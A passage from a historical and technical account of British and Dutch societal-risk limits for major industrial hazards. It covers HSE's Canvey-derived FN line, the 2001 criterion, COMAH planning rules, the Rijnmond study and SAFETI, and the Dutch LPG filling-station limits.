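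Occidental had already abandoned its refinery, and United Refineries never built the other one. Residents avoided the extra risk that HSE had been willing to allow in 1978 because demand for refineries fell and the projects were delayed. HSE had not withdrawn its view that the new plants could go ahead subject to conditions.

HSE wrote in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, that Parliament had discussed the Canvey reports and that ministers had deemed the risk "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE had no limit to test the total risk against in 1978, and the total that remained after the improvements later became the limit.

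### A line for every port

In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised the Health and Safety Commission, completed a study of dangerous goods on roads and railways and in ports. Its sub-committee wanted a benchmark for existing risks to people already living nearby. It started from the second Canvey report and set the upper limit of societal risk for a local community at a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 500 deaths.

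The sub-committee then drew a line through that point on an FN graph, with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Under this rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A steeper line would have demanded more than that for large disasters, and the sub-committee chose not to. The limit for accidents that kill N or more people is

F = 0.1 / N per year.

This gives limits of 1 in 500 a year for fifty deaths, 1 in 5,000 for five hundred and 1 in 10,000 for a thousand. The sub-committee called these limits the local intolerability line and set the level of negligible risk a thousand times lower.

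The line is the same for every port, however much cargo it handles. The sub-committee also wanted to know whether a port's risk was high for its amount of trade. It divided Canvey's risk by Canvey's tonnage of dangerous goods, then multiplied the result by each other port's tonnage to get that port's scrutiny level. A port whose calculated risk approached this level was about as dangerous per tonne as Canvey, and the sub-committee thought it deserved a special study to check that operators were taking every reasonably practicable measure.

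For accidents that kill 500 people or more, the two tests work out as follows.

| Tonnage of dangerous goods | Scrutiny level | Intolerability line |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Canvey's | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Equal to Canvey's | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Twice Canvey's | 1 in 2,500 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |

Suppose the smaller port has a calculated risk of 1 in 8,000. This is within the limit but above the scrutiny level, because each tonne brings more risk than it did at Canvey, and somebody should find out why. Suppose the larger port has a calculated risk of 1 in 4,000. It is safer per tonne than Canvey, but the risk to the people around it is already intolerable, and they do not have to accept more risk just because more trade passes their homes. Only the intolerability line matters for this port, since a scrutiny level of 1 in 2,500 would prompt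 a study only after the risk had gone well past the limit.

Scrutiny levels would be useful for dividing a permitted total of risk among neighbouring ports, but only while the ports' combined tonnage is no greater than Canvey's. Two ports next to the same town, each with half of Canvey's tonnage and exactly at its scrutiny level, would together expose the town to the Canvey limit. If each were at the intolerability line instead, the town would face twice the limit. Four ports of that size would also expose the town to twice the limit, even with each at its scrutiny level. The sub-committee did not propose the levels as shares of a permitted total, and a port that exceeded its level had broken no limit.

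The sub-committee applied the Canvey line to any one major road or rail route, and to the whole national trade in any one substance, so that no community beside a route would face a higher societal risk from it than Canvey's did. As HSE describes them, the tests do not add a railway's risk to that of a port in the same town, so the railway and the port could both pass while the town's total risk exceeded the line.

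The sub-committee did add up risks for the country as a whole. It set a national scrutiny level by multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne by the total tonnage of dangerous goods that Britain handled, and compared the combined road and rail risks with that level. It could not decide whether this level, or any other, was intolerable for the nation. HSE could not settle on an intolerable level for a national programme of reactors either, but it did compare the reactors with Canvey. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey.

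HSE defended this wide use of one local study by arguing that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all examined the Canvey work. It saw little sign of serious challenge, except sometimes from industry over cost. But ministers had been deciding what to do about plants already on the island, where closing a site was the expensive option, so their decision is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would accept if asked beforehand.

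The limit also depends on the methods used in 1981. If the second report overstated Canvey's risk by a factor of three, a port that analysts assess accurately could impose three times the risk that ministers actually tolerated and still meet the limit. The errors cancel only if analysts overstate the other port's risk by the same factor.

### Fifty deaths instead of five hundred

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* kept the frequency used in the Canvey limit but applied it to a smaller number of deaths. HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills fifty or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The Canvey line sets the limit for fifty deaths at 1 in 500 a year, so the 2001 criterion is ten times stricter.

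HSE gave only one point. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for HSE's inspectors and since withdrawn, drew a line through that point with the same slope as Canvey's. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, the British rules for sites with large stocks of dangerous substances.) The two lines compare as follows.

| Accidents that kill at least | Canvey line, 1991 | 2001 criterion, extended |
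|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 people | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

The source of risk covered by the limit also changed. The 1991 limit was for the risk to a local community, whereas the 2001 criterion is for "a single major industrial activity". A footnote defines this as an activity whose risk is assessed as a whole, and gives as examples a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, and all the chemical units that one company controls "in one location or within a site boundary". The last phrase might cover a chemical park that several firms share behind one fence. It could hardly cover Canvey and Thurrock, the cluster from which HSE had derived the criterion, where at least seven operators had separate sites spread over nine miles.

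Ten sites that each just met the 2001 criterion would together reach the Canvey line, but HSE did not say that it meant to limit each site to a tenth of the risk a community should bear. It said that the criteria rested on the risk society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey, and that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances had later endorsed the limit. The committee's limit was for 500 deaths, and in the passage that sets the criterion, HSE gave no reason for replacing 500 with 50.

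The closest thing to a reason is a remark that the criterion applies particularly "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard". In 1992 HSE had written that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had such a choice, which could justify a stricter figure than the one for Canvey. But HSE's own example fits this explanation poorly, because it is a major chemical site that continues to operate next to a housing estate, much the situation ministers faced on Canvey.

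The criterion would also be incomplete as a way of dividing a total risk among sites, because HSE did not say how many sites may stand near the same homes or what happens when another arrives. With two sites at the limit, residents would face a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of an accident that kills at least fifty, which is well below the Canvey line. With twenty, the chance would be 1 in 250, twice what the line allows. Residents of a small cluster get more protection than the 1991 line would give them, but only because the figure for each site happens to be low.

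HSE described its criteria as guidelines to be used with common sense, and said that some of them were under review. UKOPA (2007), the association of companies that run Britain's onshore pipelines, noted after a meeting that HSE had still declared no formal policy on FN curves apart from the single point published in 2001. Pipelines, which the footnote lists as an example, were not yet formally part of HSE's work on societal risk.

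### The sites above the limit

The COMAH regulations of 1999 required operators of the most hazardous establishments to submit safety reports covering the likelihood of major accidents, how far the effects would reach and how many people they could harm. From 2001 to 2004 HSE used this information to make initial estimates of societal risk around every COMAH site. O'Donnell reported that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) put the number likely to need new policies at about 55, and the list HSE issued for consultation had 54.

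That is about one site in 28. The count includes only sites that exceeded the limit by themselves, so it leaves out any community where several sites each comply but their combined risk is above the limit.

HSE did not order operators on the list to reduce their risk, even though it had proposed to call that risk intolerable. In its guidance, HSE told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It said that operators should voluntarily adopt measures of low or reasonable cost in the short term, and that larger reductions could wait until old plant was due for replacement.

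Societal risk could still affect how much an operator had to spend. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, judgements about whether a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. Inspectors could express this as a multiplier on the precaution's benefit. Suppose a precaution would prevent an expected 0.02 deaths over the life of a plant. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the benefit about £33,000. With a multiplier of 2, the operator would have to pay up to £66,000, and with a multiplier of 10, the highest that anyone had suggested to HSE, up to £330,000.

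HSE admitted that it was unclear how fast the multiplier should rise with the risk. Its guidance was for assessing one establishment's safety report, so the multiplier would depend on that establishment's own risk. If inspectors used the residents' total risk instead, every operator nearby would have a stronger duty to spend, including those that add little to that risk. HSE could have done this without giving any firm a numerical share of the risk, but nothing in the guidance suggests that it considered doing so.

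### Who pays when the risk rises

In April 2007 HSE opened a public consultation, on behalf of a task group from several government departments, on whether site operators and planning authorities should take societal risk into account. O'Donnell wrote that the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire had added urgency to the work. HSE received 94 responses, mostly from companies, trade associations, councils and other organisations. It classed only eight of the respondents as members of the public.

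Respondents largely agreed on the general principle. HSE's summary of the responses, *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, shows that 97 percent of those who answered wanted societal risk used in the control of major hazard sites, and 91 percent thought operators should consider it when deciding what precautions were reasonably practicable.

Money was more contentious, because a site's societal risk can rise without any change at the site. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 3,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill forty people. It meets the 2001 criterion because no accident there would kill fifty. If a developer then builds houses nearby, the same accident would kill sixty, and the plant would exceed the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

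Companies told HSE that it would be unfair to penalise them for the decisions of planners and developers. They also worried about competing with sites elsewhere in Europe. A few respondents wanted industry to install precautions even if they were not reasonably practicable. Most thought that whoever caused an increase in risk should pay, meaning the operator if it changed something on the site, or the developer if new buildings brought more people within range.

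HSE had asked the narrower question of whether to consider sharing the cost of precautions that would allow a development to go ahead. Of the 68 who answered, 60 percent said yes and 40 percent said no. But the question seems to have confused people, and most wrote about who should pay instead of whether to share, so the split is poor evidence of support for cost sharing. Respondents also did not agree on a method, suggesting levies on builders, tax incentives, contributions from developers and conditions attached to planning permission.

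Charging whoever causes the increase is sensible when one operator faces one developer, and the industry's complaint about new housing is fair, since the operator could not have prevented it. The rule is harder to defend in a cluster. If two plants each have a 1 in 8,000 chance of an accident that kills at least fifty, their total is 1 in 4,000, which exceeds the limit. The second plant to arrive would pay for everything because it caused the increase, although both contribute equally to the danger and the older one may be much cheaper to improve. HSE's summary lists operators, developers and government as possible payers, but it does not discuss payments between neighbouring operators.

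After the consultation, ministers agreed to go ahead with work on implementation. HSE set up an advisory group on technical questions and another for local planners, and ran trials with three volunteer planning authorities whose areas contained seven major hazard sites. Analysts calculated societal risk for the people living there at the time and for the larger population that local plans would bring. They also tested maps showing expected deaths per year in each hectare, which would let planners see where more housing was inadvisable.

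The trials were meant to fill a gap in the planning advice. O'Donnell explained that HSE counted the people in a proposed development but not those already living around the site. A council could therefore approve one small estate after another, each acceptable on its own, while the number of people within range of an accident kept growing. He expected the new approach to begin in 2010 or 2011, if other departments agreed.

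### Planning advice near several hazards

HSE's current planning method, last updated in April 2025, still follows rules based on individual risk that it has used since 2002. For a typical major hazard site, HSE maps the yearly chance that a resident at each location would receive a dangerous dose, which would kill about 1 percent of the people exposed to it. Contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million enclose the inner, middle and outer zones. HSE assumes that the site holds as much of each dangerous substance as its permission allows.

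HSE then assigns the proposed development a sensitivity level from 1 to 4. An ordinary small workplace is level 1, a small housing estate is level 2, most schools and estates of more than thirty homes are level 3, and a large hospital is level 4. HSE advises against level 2 developments in the inner zone, level 3 in the inner and middle zones, and level 4 in all three. The advice therefore takes some account of how many people could die in a single accident, although HSE does not calculate an FN curve.

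Rule 2 of the method deals with land near more than one major hazard. HSE finds which zone the development lies in for each site or pipeline, then bases its advice on the most restrictive zone, without adding the risks together.

Suppose a developer wants to build forty houses where each of three plants poses a risk of 0.8 in a million. The land is in each plant's outer zone, so HSE would not advise against the houses, although their residents would face a combined risk of 2.4 in a million. If a single plant posed the same risk, the land would be in its middle zone and HSE would advise against building.

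The rule often makes no difference, because the middle zone covers a tenfold range. If two plants pose risks of 2 and 3 in a million, the land is in the middle zone whether HSE takes the higher figure or the sum. With three plants, the total cannot be more than three times the highest risk. Rule 2 goes wrong mainly where several plants pose similar risks just below a boundary, and it is more likely to go wrong as the number of plants grows.

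The rule lets a council get an answer online without waiting for anyone to combine several safety studies. It also avoids adding together two kinds of zone that cannot simply be added, those based on the likelihood of harm and those based on how far the worst effects would reach. But where HSE has contours of the same kind for neighbouring sites, it could add the underlying values. HSE already does a similar sum for the people exposed. If one proposal includes shops, a cinema and a library, it adds up their floor space before setting the sensitivity level.

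HSE only gives advice. The planning authority decides, and must weigh the danger against local needs. HSE can ask the government to take over a case, but normally does so only when its concern is exceptional. The authority therefore has to judge whether a place is safe enough to build on, but Rule 2 does not give it the total risk there.

### What neighbouring operators must tell each other

British law requires neighbouring operators to consider one another when an accident might spread. Under the current COMAH regulations, which date from 2015, the authorities must identify groups of establishments whose position and stocks of dangerous substances could make a major accident more likely or more serious. They then notify the operators, who must give one another the information needed to take account of the overall hazard in their safety policies, safety reports and internal emergency plans.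 The operators must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites, and supply information to the authority that prepares the emergency plan for the surrounding area.

The duty fills part of the gap HSE found in 1978, when no company at Canvey had systematically studied the danger beyond its own fence. HSE's withdrawn guidance describes a way to prepare a safety report in which the operator shows the nearby installations that might start an accident at its site or be affected by one there, including those the authorities have designated as domino sites.

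Operators can carry out these duties without calculating the combined risk to residents, and the regulations set no limit on that risk for operators to share. The authorities also group sites by whether an accident could spread or grow worse because the sites are close together. Two plants several kilometres apart may be unable to damage each other, even though a toxic cloud from either could reach the homes between them. Their operators might then have no domino duties towards each other, and HSE would judge a proposal for more homes there by the stricter of the two plants' zones.

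## The Rijnmond study of six installations, 1978 to 1982

In November 1978, five months after HSE published its first Canvey report, the local authority for Rijnmond, the Rotterdam port area, announced a plan for research into industrial safety. Rijnmond stretches from Rotterdam west to the North Sea. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* gives its size as roughly 15 kilometres by 40, about ten times the area of the Canvey study, and its population as about one million. Ale gives about two million, perhaps for a wider area. Rijnmond had five oil refineries, with a combined capacity of 81 million tonnes a year, and large petrochemical works belonging to Shell, Gulf and Esso.

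The study that followed analysed six installations in great detail. The authority wanted to know whether anyone could usefully calculate the risks of such plants, and it chose these six to cover different materials and technologies. The study therefore gives no total risk for Rijnmond. To calculate one, the authority needed a list of every hazardous installation in the area and a much faster method, and it pursued both in a separate project.

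### The explosions and the residents' committee

In 1968 an explosion at Shell's works in Rijnmond killed two people and, by Ale's account, damaged thousands of houses and a shopping centre. Another explosion in the area in 1974 killed nobody but did extensive damage. In 1975 a cloud of flammable gas exploded at the chemical company DSM's plant at Beek, in the south of the country, and killed 14 people. (Ale gives both 1975 and 1976 for Beek, but other accounts agree on 1975.) DSM was a part-owner of the works at Flixborough, and after the disaster there it had insisted that such an accident was impossible in the Netherlands.

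The blasts at Flixborough and Beek did far more damage than even experts had expected, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the field. In 1975 the Dutch were also arguing about whether to let LNG tankers into Rotterdam, and some people predicted gas explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. The history traces the demand for numerical risk estimates partly to this debate. Industry did little to calm residents, and Ale reports that a Shell director said people could choose between accepting the risk and being unemployed.

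The Rijnmond authority issued a first note on industrial hazards in 1976. Industry strongly criticised it, and the dispute led to a commission on the safety of local residents, known by its Dutch initials as COVO. COVO, whose members included the Labour Inspectorate and the Rijnmond authority, commissioned the study. Ale says the Canvey investigation inspired it. The consultancy Cremer & Warner, which also reviewed the Canvey report, did the analysis, with companies and officials taking part.

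### Six samples from a large area

Five of the six installations were stores, which held acrylonitrile (a poisonous, flammable liquid used to make plastics and fibres), ammonia, chlorine, LNG and propylene. The sixth was part of a hydrodesulphuriser, a refinery unit that removes sulphur from oil and produces poisonous hydrogen sulphide. The Rijnmond Public Authority says the selection covers a range of hazards, including toxic and flammable substances and storage under pressure or at very low temperatures.

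A steering committee managed the project and screened its safety data. The six installations were chosen for variety, so they were not necessarily the most dangerous plants in Rijnmond, nor necessarily near the same homes.

The main difference in scope from Canvey is that Cremer & Warner added up the risks of possible accidents within each of six installations. The Canvey team added up the risks from at least seven operators' plants, and from the transport between them, for people in one area nine miles long. A reader could add the six Rijnmond results together, but the sum would leave out every other plant in Rijnmond. A particular resident would also learn very little from it, because some of the six installations might be too far away to harm them.

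### How the calculation worked

Cremer & Warner used a full quantitative risk assessment, which tries to cover every way the plant could fail. Cox and Comer called this the "classical" method in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant*.

Analysts begin the search for failures by listing the hazardous materials on the site and the equipment that contains them. They also use checklists and hazard and operability studies, in which a team goes through the design and asks what would happen if, say, the pressure in a pipe were too high. Some failures are distinct events, such as a vessel bursting. Others, such as holes in a pipe, can be any size. Because nobody can calculate the effects of every possible hole, analysts divide the holes into groups, pick a typical hole for each group and give it the group's combined frequency. They count some accidents twice if the groups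 overlap and miss some if there are gaps between them.

Analysts can use records of similar equipment to estimate how often ordinary leaks and breaks occur. Failures that a control system should prevent are harder to estimate, and for these Cremer & Warner drew fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of smaller faults that would lead to an accident. For example, suppose a tank overflows only if its level gauge sticks and a separate alarm fails. If the gauge sticks once in ten years and the alarm fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years, assuming the two faults are independent.

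The next step is to model how fast the escaping material leaves the tank or pipe, how quickly it evaporates and how far the cloud spreads before it becomes too thin to burn or poison anyone. The analyst also has to work out who would die. For explosions, Cremer & Warner assumed that the blast would kill everyone indoors wherever it raised the air pressure by at least 0.3 bar. For chlorine, they used an equation, prepared for the US Coast Guard, that calculates the chance of death from the concentration of gas and the length of exposure. Harris and Roodbol report in *A Risk Assessment Model Applied to Transportation Problems* that the equation mostly overestimated deaths when analysts checked it against real accidents.

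Where a flammable cloud goes depends on the wind, and the harm it does depends on where it catches fire. Cox and Comer wrote out the frequency of each outcome for a simplified version of the method, which followed the same logic:

F = Fₑ × P_w × Pₙ × (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ₋₁).

Here Fₑ is the yearly frequency of the release, and P_w is the chance of a particular weather type and wind direction. Pₙ is the chance that the nth ignition source lights the cloud when the cloud reaches it. The terms in brackets give the chance that the cloud has passed all the earlier sources without catching fire.

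Suppose a pipe breaks on average once in 1,000 years, and 5 percent of the time the wind would carry the gas across a road and then over a housing estate. The cloud has a 30 percent chance of igniting at the road and, if it doesn't, a 60 percent chance of igniting at the estate. In a million years, it would ignite on average 15 times at the road and 21 times at the estate, and would disperse without igniting 14 times. A model in which the cloud always ignites at the road would leave out the ignitions at the estate, which are probably the worst accidents.

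To calculate individual risk, the analyst adds each outcome's frequency to every point on the map where that outcome would kill someone, then joins points of equal risk to draw contours around the plant. For societal risk, the analyst counts the people inside the affected area and adds the outcome to the FN curve. The study repeated this for a very large number of outcomes at each installation. It also tabulated the average number of deaths a year, separately for employees and the population.

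### What Battelle disputed

The Rijnmond Public Authority asked the Battelle institute in Frankfurt for a second opinion, mainly on the models for release, spread and explosion. Battelle agreed with most of Cremer & Warner's models and with how the firm had used them. Its objections appear in the authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*.

| Battelle's objection | Effect of correcting it |
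|---|---|
| The study left out the possibility that an acrylonitrile or LNG tank and the containment wall around it would fail together | Higher risk |
| It left out the bursting of an acrylonitrile tank when the contents react with themselves | Higher risk |
| It should have used another theory for mixtures of liquid and gas escaping from a break | Less harm in many cases |
| It should have allowed in detail for the local terrain, which affects how spilled liquid and heavy gas spread | Less harm in most cases |
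| It should have estimated people's chances of escaping once they smelled the gas | Less harm |
| It underestimated or did not analyse what was uncertain about the initial temperature and dilution of the gas after a pressurised tank burst | Wider uncertainty |
| Nobody had tested the model of heavy gas at the low concentrations at which some gases are poisonous | Wider uncertainty for the chlorine tank |

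The last point concerned the worst accident at the chlorine store, a tank rupture. Experiments had confirmed the model for flammable gas down to the concentration below which the gas can't burn, which for propane is about 2 percent, or 20,000 parts per million. Chlorine can kill at a few hundred parts per million, so the analysts had to follow the cloud until it was perhaps fifty times thinner. The model might still have been right at such low concentrations, but no experiment had confirmed it.

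Battelle also thought that Cremer & Warner had modelled explosions unrealistically, because a cloud of heavy gas spreads out flat. This made little difference to the cases in the study under the 0.3 bar rule. But windows can break much further from an explosion, and the model would have greatly overstated the casualties if the study had counted people hurt by them.

Since some corrections would raise the estimated risk and others would lower it, the review does not show whether the study's results were too high or too low overall. The most serious problem seems to be the accidents left out for the acrylonitrile and LNG stores. An analyst can allow for a doubtful frequency by multiplying it by ten, but this does not account for an accident missing from the study. Battelle could see no physical or statistical reason for leaving these accidents out, and thought they might add significantly to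 the total. A containment wall is meant to hold the liquid when the tank fails, so a study that always assumes the wall will hold could miss some of the largest spills.

### How uncertain the figures were

Battelle concluded that Cremer & Warner had underestimated the uncertainty in their results. According to Cox and Comer, the acknowledged uncertainty was already a factor of ten in either direction for most of the final risk figures, and possibly a factor of a hundred in some cases. With a factor of ten, a calculated risk of 1 in a million could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million.

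One reason was the lack of good data on how often equipment fails. According to the history of Dutch safety science, early risk analysts often had to use expert judgement to extend limited records to other equipment. Dutch calculation rules kept many of the study's failure frequencies for decades, although newer research mostly gave higher ones.

Cox and Comer considered the results good enough to distinguish between plants with very different levels of danger and to make a general comparison with other risks. That judgment is reasonable when one plant appears a thousand times more dangerous than another. The figures are much less useful for deciding whether the combined risk from several plants is just above or below a limit.

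As at Canvey, uneven errors could also distort each operator's share of the total. If three plants have equal calculated risks but the figure for one is ten times too low, that plant accounts for more than four fifths of the true total. An authority that relied on the calculated figures would ask all three operators for equal reductions and leave most of the risk in place.

### An inventory of every hazardous installation

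The authority still wanted to know the risk from the whole industrial complex. It started a project called IGOR to list all the installations in Rijnmond that could cause a major accident. Applying the full method to all of them would have been far too laborious, so the project's steering committee oversaw a study of less laborious methods. Cox and Comer of the consultancy Technica published the findings.

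They measured the work in person-days per unit. A unit was a distinct part of a plant, such as a group of storage spheres or the furnace section of a cracker. The last column below applies their estimates to an invented area with 1,000 units.

| Method | Person-days to set up | Person-days per unit | Total for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full analysis | 0 | 25 | 25,000 |
| Simplified analysis, similar failures grouped afresh for each plant | 180 | 3.5 | 3,680 |
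| Simplified analysis, standard failures | 190 | 2.6 | 2,790 |
| Correlation with several plant characteristics | 350 | 2.2 | 2,550 |
| Correlation with two plant characteristics | 180 | 1.3 | 1,480 |

A full analysis of the area would take one person more than a century. Using standard failures would reduce this to about thirteen years, or a little over a year for a team of twelve. On these figures, the simplified method already takes less work for nine units. The estimates assume analysts with some practice, so the first few plants would take longer.

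Using standard failures saved time because analysts had to do most of the difficult calculations only once. They would work out the effects of a fixed set of releases in every kind of weather and store the results in a computer. For each possible failure at a real plant, they would make one quick calculation, such as how far the gas would travel in standard weather, and use the result to find the closest stored release. The computer would then combine the stored results with data on the local population, wind and sources of ignition. Cox and Comer expected only a small loss of accuracy, partly because a simpler calculation is easier to check by hand.

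In the version with two characteristics, the analyst gives each unit one number for how often it is likely to fail and another for how far its accidents could reach. Risk is highest at the unit and falls to zero at the edge of its reach. For simplicity, this example assumes that it falls in a straight line. Unit A has a risk of 100 in a million at its centre and a reach of 1 kilometre, while Unit B has a risk of 10 in a million and a reach of 4 kilometres. A house 800 metres from A and 2 kilometres from B gets 20 in a million from A and 5 from B, for a total of 25. Maps of this kind are quick to add up, but they cannot show where a cloud would ignite.

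Cox and Comer recommended the simplified analysis for particular plants and for planning, and the version with two numbers for ranking hazards or surveying very many plants. They advised against the correlation with several characteristics because it was expensive to develop and might not work, and because people without technical training would find it hard to believe a result that did not come from a recognisable model of an accident.

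They also proposed to adjust the failure frequencies for how well each plant was run. Assessors would visit the site, look at things such as training, maintenance records and the investigation of past incidents, and score the management. A good score would lower all the plant's frequencies by the same factor, and a bad one would raise them. This would give operators a reason to improve their management, which a calculation based on average equipment failures does not. But nobody had done the research needed to decide how much a given score should change the risk, and management can get much better or worse during the life of a plant.

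For a cluster, the program's most important feature was its final step, which gave a result for all the plants together. It could also print the risk for each unit and each plant, so an authority could see the total and each operator's contribution without reconciling separate safety studies.

### SAFETI and the companies' refusal

At the Rijnmond authority's suggestion, the national ministry responsible for the environment took over the development of computer methods. Technica's work led to a program called SAFETI. Harris, from Technica, and Roodbol, from the authority's environmental department, wrote that the aim was to assess Rijnmond's entire inventory of hazardous materials.

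SAFETI divides the map into squares 100 metres across. For each possible release, it calculates the chance of death in every square, combines this with the frequency of the release and the weather, and adds the result to the square's running total. Calculating societal risk also requires the number of people in each square, which Dutch analysts estimated from census and postal data, with separate files for day and night. The program made some allowance for people who escape or take shelter from a toxic cloud, which Battelle had missed in the earlier study.

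Harris and Roodbol described its use for transport. Rijnmond's only chlorine manufacturer could not meet local demand, so trains brought in about 154,000 tonnes a year. They ran between midnight and six in the morning, at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, and no other train could move in the area while they ran. The project assessed the risks of moving chlorine and ammonia by ship, barge, road, rail and pipeline. The authority could add all these risks together, "as is the real case", and see how much each substance and each form of transport contributed.

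They had more confidence in SAFETI's comparisons than in its absolute figures. If the number of chlorine trains doubles and nothing else changes, the frequency of accidents causing any given number of deaths also doubles, even if the original estimate was badly wrong. This made the program useful for choosing between routes, and it had already helped with one such decision. Comparisons are less useful for judging whether the risk on the chosen route is low enough.

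The chemical companies that had taken part in the pilot study refused to help develop the new methods. Ale, who worked on Dutch risk policy at the time and co-wrote an early paper on the methods, says they argued that they would not help build weapons for the "enemy". Their worry is understandable, because a fast program would let an authority check a company's figures or compare it with its neighbours without commissioning a long study each time. The work continued anyway, and SAFETI later became compulsory for permit applications in the Netherlands. The authorities still depended on the companies for information about their plants. Cox and Comer found that, once a computer did the calculations, almost all the remaining labour went into gathering and preparing data.

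Members of COVO had also found that calculating a risk was not enough to decide whether to accept it. American researchers had already studied the social and psychological side of that question, but the Dutch expected people in the Netherlands to see some risks differently. A second line of research therefore began on how Dutch people perceived risk, while the ministry worked on the software.

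## Dutch limits for one source and for all sources together, 1984 to 2003

While the Rijnmond authority was learning to add up the risks of a whole port, the national government was arguing over one product, LPG. Before the 1973 oil crisis, oil exporters burned off unwanted propane and butane. Afterwards they charged for the whole barrel, including these gases, so oil companies had to find customers for them. Ale describes how the companies turned to plastics makers and to motorists, who paid less tax on LPG than on petrol or diesel. Applications to open LPG filling stations rose sharply.

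In 1978 a road tanker hit a wall and exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain, killing more than 200 people. That December a tanker caught fire and exploded at a filling station in Wijchen, the Netherlands. The driver reacted quickly and nobody was hurt, but the explosion wrecked the station. The same year, the government's chief environmental inspector issued interim rules limiting the buildings around each station.

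| Distance from the storage tank or filling point | Most homes allowed | Most office workers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 metres | None | None |
| 25 to 50 metres | 2 | 10 |
| 50 to 100 metres | 8 | 30 |
| 100 to 150 metres | 15 | 60 |
| Over 150 metres | No limit | No limit |

Ale calls this the first government safety measure to link planning around a hazard to the risk to third parties. The rules kept down the number of people one accident could kill, and nobody had to calculate a risk to apply them. They treated each station separately, so a house 120 metres from each of two stations counted once towards each station's allowance. The house could lawfully stand there even though an accident at either station might kill the people inside.

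### The argument about residual risk

Ministers also had to decide where LPG could enter the country and how it would travel. The environment ministry wanted to concentrate the trade in Rijnmond, while other provinces and the economics ministry wanted to leave the choice to the market. A 1979 policy paper was ambiguous. It could be read as saying that the country had room for only one terminal, or that it had room for a terminal, without ruling out others. The wording mattered because a pipeline to Germany, much safer than road or rail, would pay for itself only if all the gas came through one place. A second terminal opened at Vlissingen, the estimated costs kept rising, and the pipeline was never built.

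An advisory council on the environment objected that a draft LPG law gave too little attention to the chain as a whole. It wanted the law to cover supply, storage, distribution and use "both individually and in conjunction with each other", and to limit the probability of an accident as well as the damage. Ale says this was the first time probability entered Dutch law-making on third-party safety. The accompanying request to consider the activities together concerned the stages of one trade, not the different hazards around one house.

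In June 1980 the cabinet gave the problem to a working committee, which soon ran into a logical difficulty. If officials compare all the alternatives, including not undertaking the activity, and decide on safety alone, they must choose the safest one, which may well be to do nothing. They would reject even a terminal with excellent safety equipment, because having no terminal would be safer.

The committee answered that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the safety measures, could be acceptable once somebody had weighed the advantages against the disadvantages. An activity could then go ahead even if its risk was above zero, or above that of the safest alternative. This is a good argument for having a stopping point, but it doesn't show that the stopping point has to be a number, since Britain's ALARP duty provided one without a number. The argument also doesn't help much with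 clusters, because the residual risk from one activity may be worth accepting by itself even when a resident lives near five other hazardous activities.

A case in Bergen op Zoom, in the south of the country, influenced the committee in 1981. An American company there could stay in business only if the authorities accepted some remaining risk. Dutch business was still refusing even to discuss a formal policy on third-party risk with the government, but the case ended in an arrangement based on a quantitative risk analysis like those in the Rijnmond study. Ale took this as proof that calculations could settle other cases too. However, this company was willing to work with a risk calculation when it might otherwise have had to close, and firms with less to lose might have been harder to persuade.

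The committee continued to look for the most cost-effective LPG measures, using a study of the whole supply chain by the research organisation TNO. The committee's chairman, Gruijters, asked whether the search for something safer could ever stop. The committee decided that it could only stop if the government had a general policy on acceptable risk that did not depend on LPG. Environmental hygiene standards already worked this way, and the committee followed their example with limit values for individual and societal risk. The Dutch wanted a limit so that officials comparing alternatives would know when they could stop, whereas the British took theirs from what ministers had tolerated at Canvey.

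### The filling stations

The government presented the resulting policy paper, the Integral Memorandum on LPG, to parliament on 2 February 1984. About 800 filling stations exceeded its limits and would have to be adapted, moved or closed. The programme to do this dealt with only 204 of them because there was not enough money. The other 600 or so had to wait for a national inventory of places over the limits, which the authorities drew up only after a fireworks explosion killed 23 people in Enschede in 2000.

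Around the time of the memorandum, the environment ministry closed its department for third-party risk, believing it had solved the problem. It reversed the closure after an LPG depot in Mexico City exploded in November 1984, killing 544 people, and a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 3,000 two weeks later.

In 2003 about 14,000 people near LPG stations still ran a risk of more than 1 in a million a year, according to *Nuchter omgaan met risico’s* (2003), a report by RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment. The government aimed to bring these risks down to the limit by 2010, twenty-six years after the memorandum.

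A rough calculation shows why the money was hard to find. If the 14,000 people ran an average annual risk of 5 in a million, LPG accidents would kill one of them about every 14 years on average. Reducing everyone's risk to 1 in a million would prevent one death about every 18 years, and the state would have to pay for work at hundreds of stations. Somebody comparing costs and lives would probably spend the money elsewhere. But the limit was meant to give every resident the same protection, including families beside stations where few other people shared the danger.

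### "Premises for Risk Management"

The LPG limits became the model for a wider policy, "Omgaan met risico's", known in English as "Premises for Risk Management". The government published a preliminary version in 1985 and the full version in 1989, with its first National Environmental Policy Plan.

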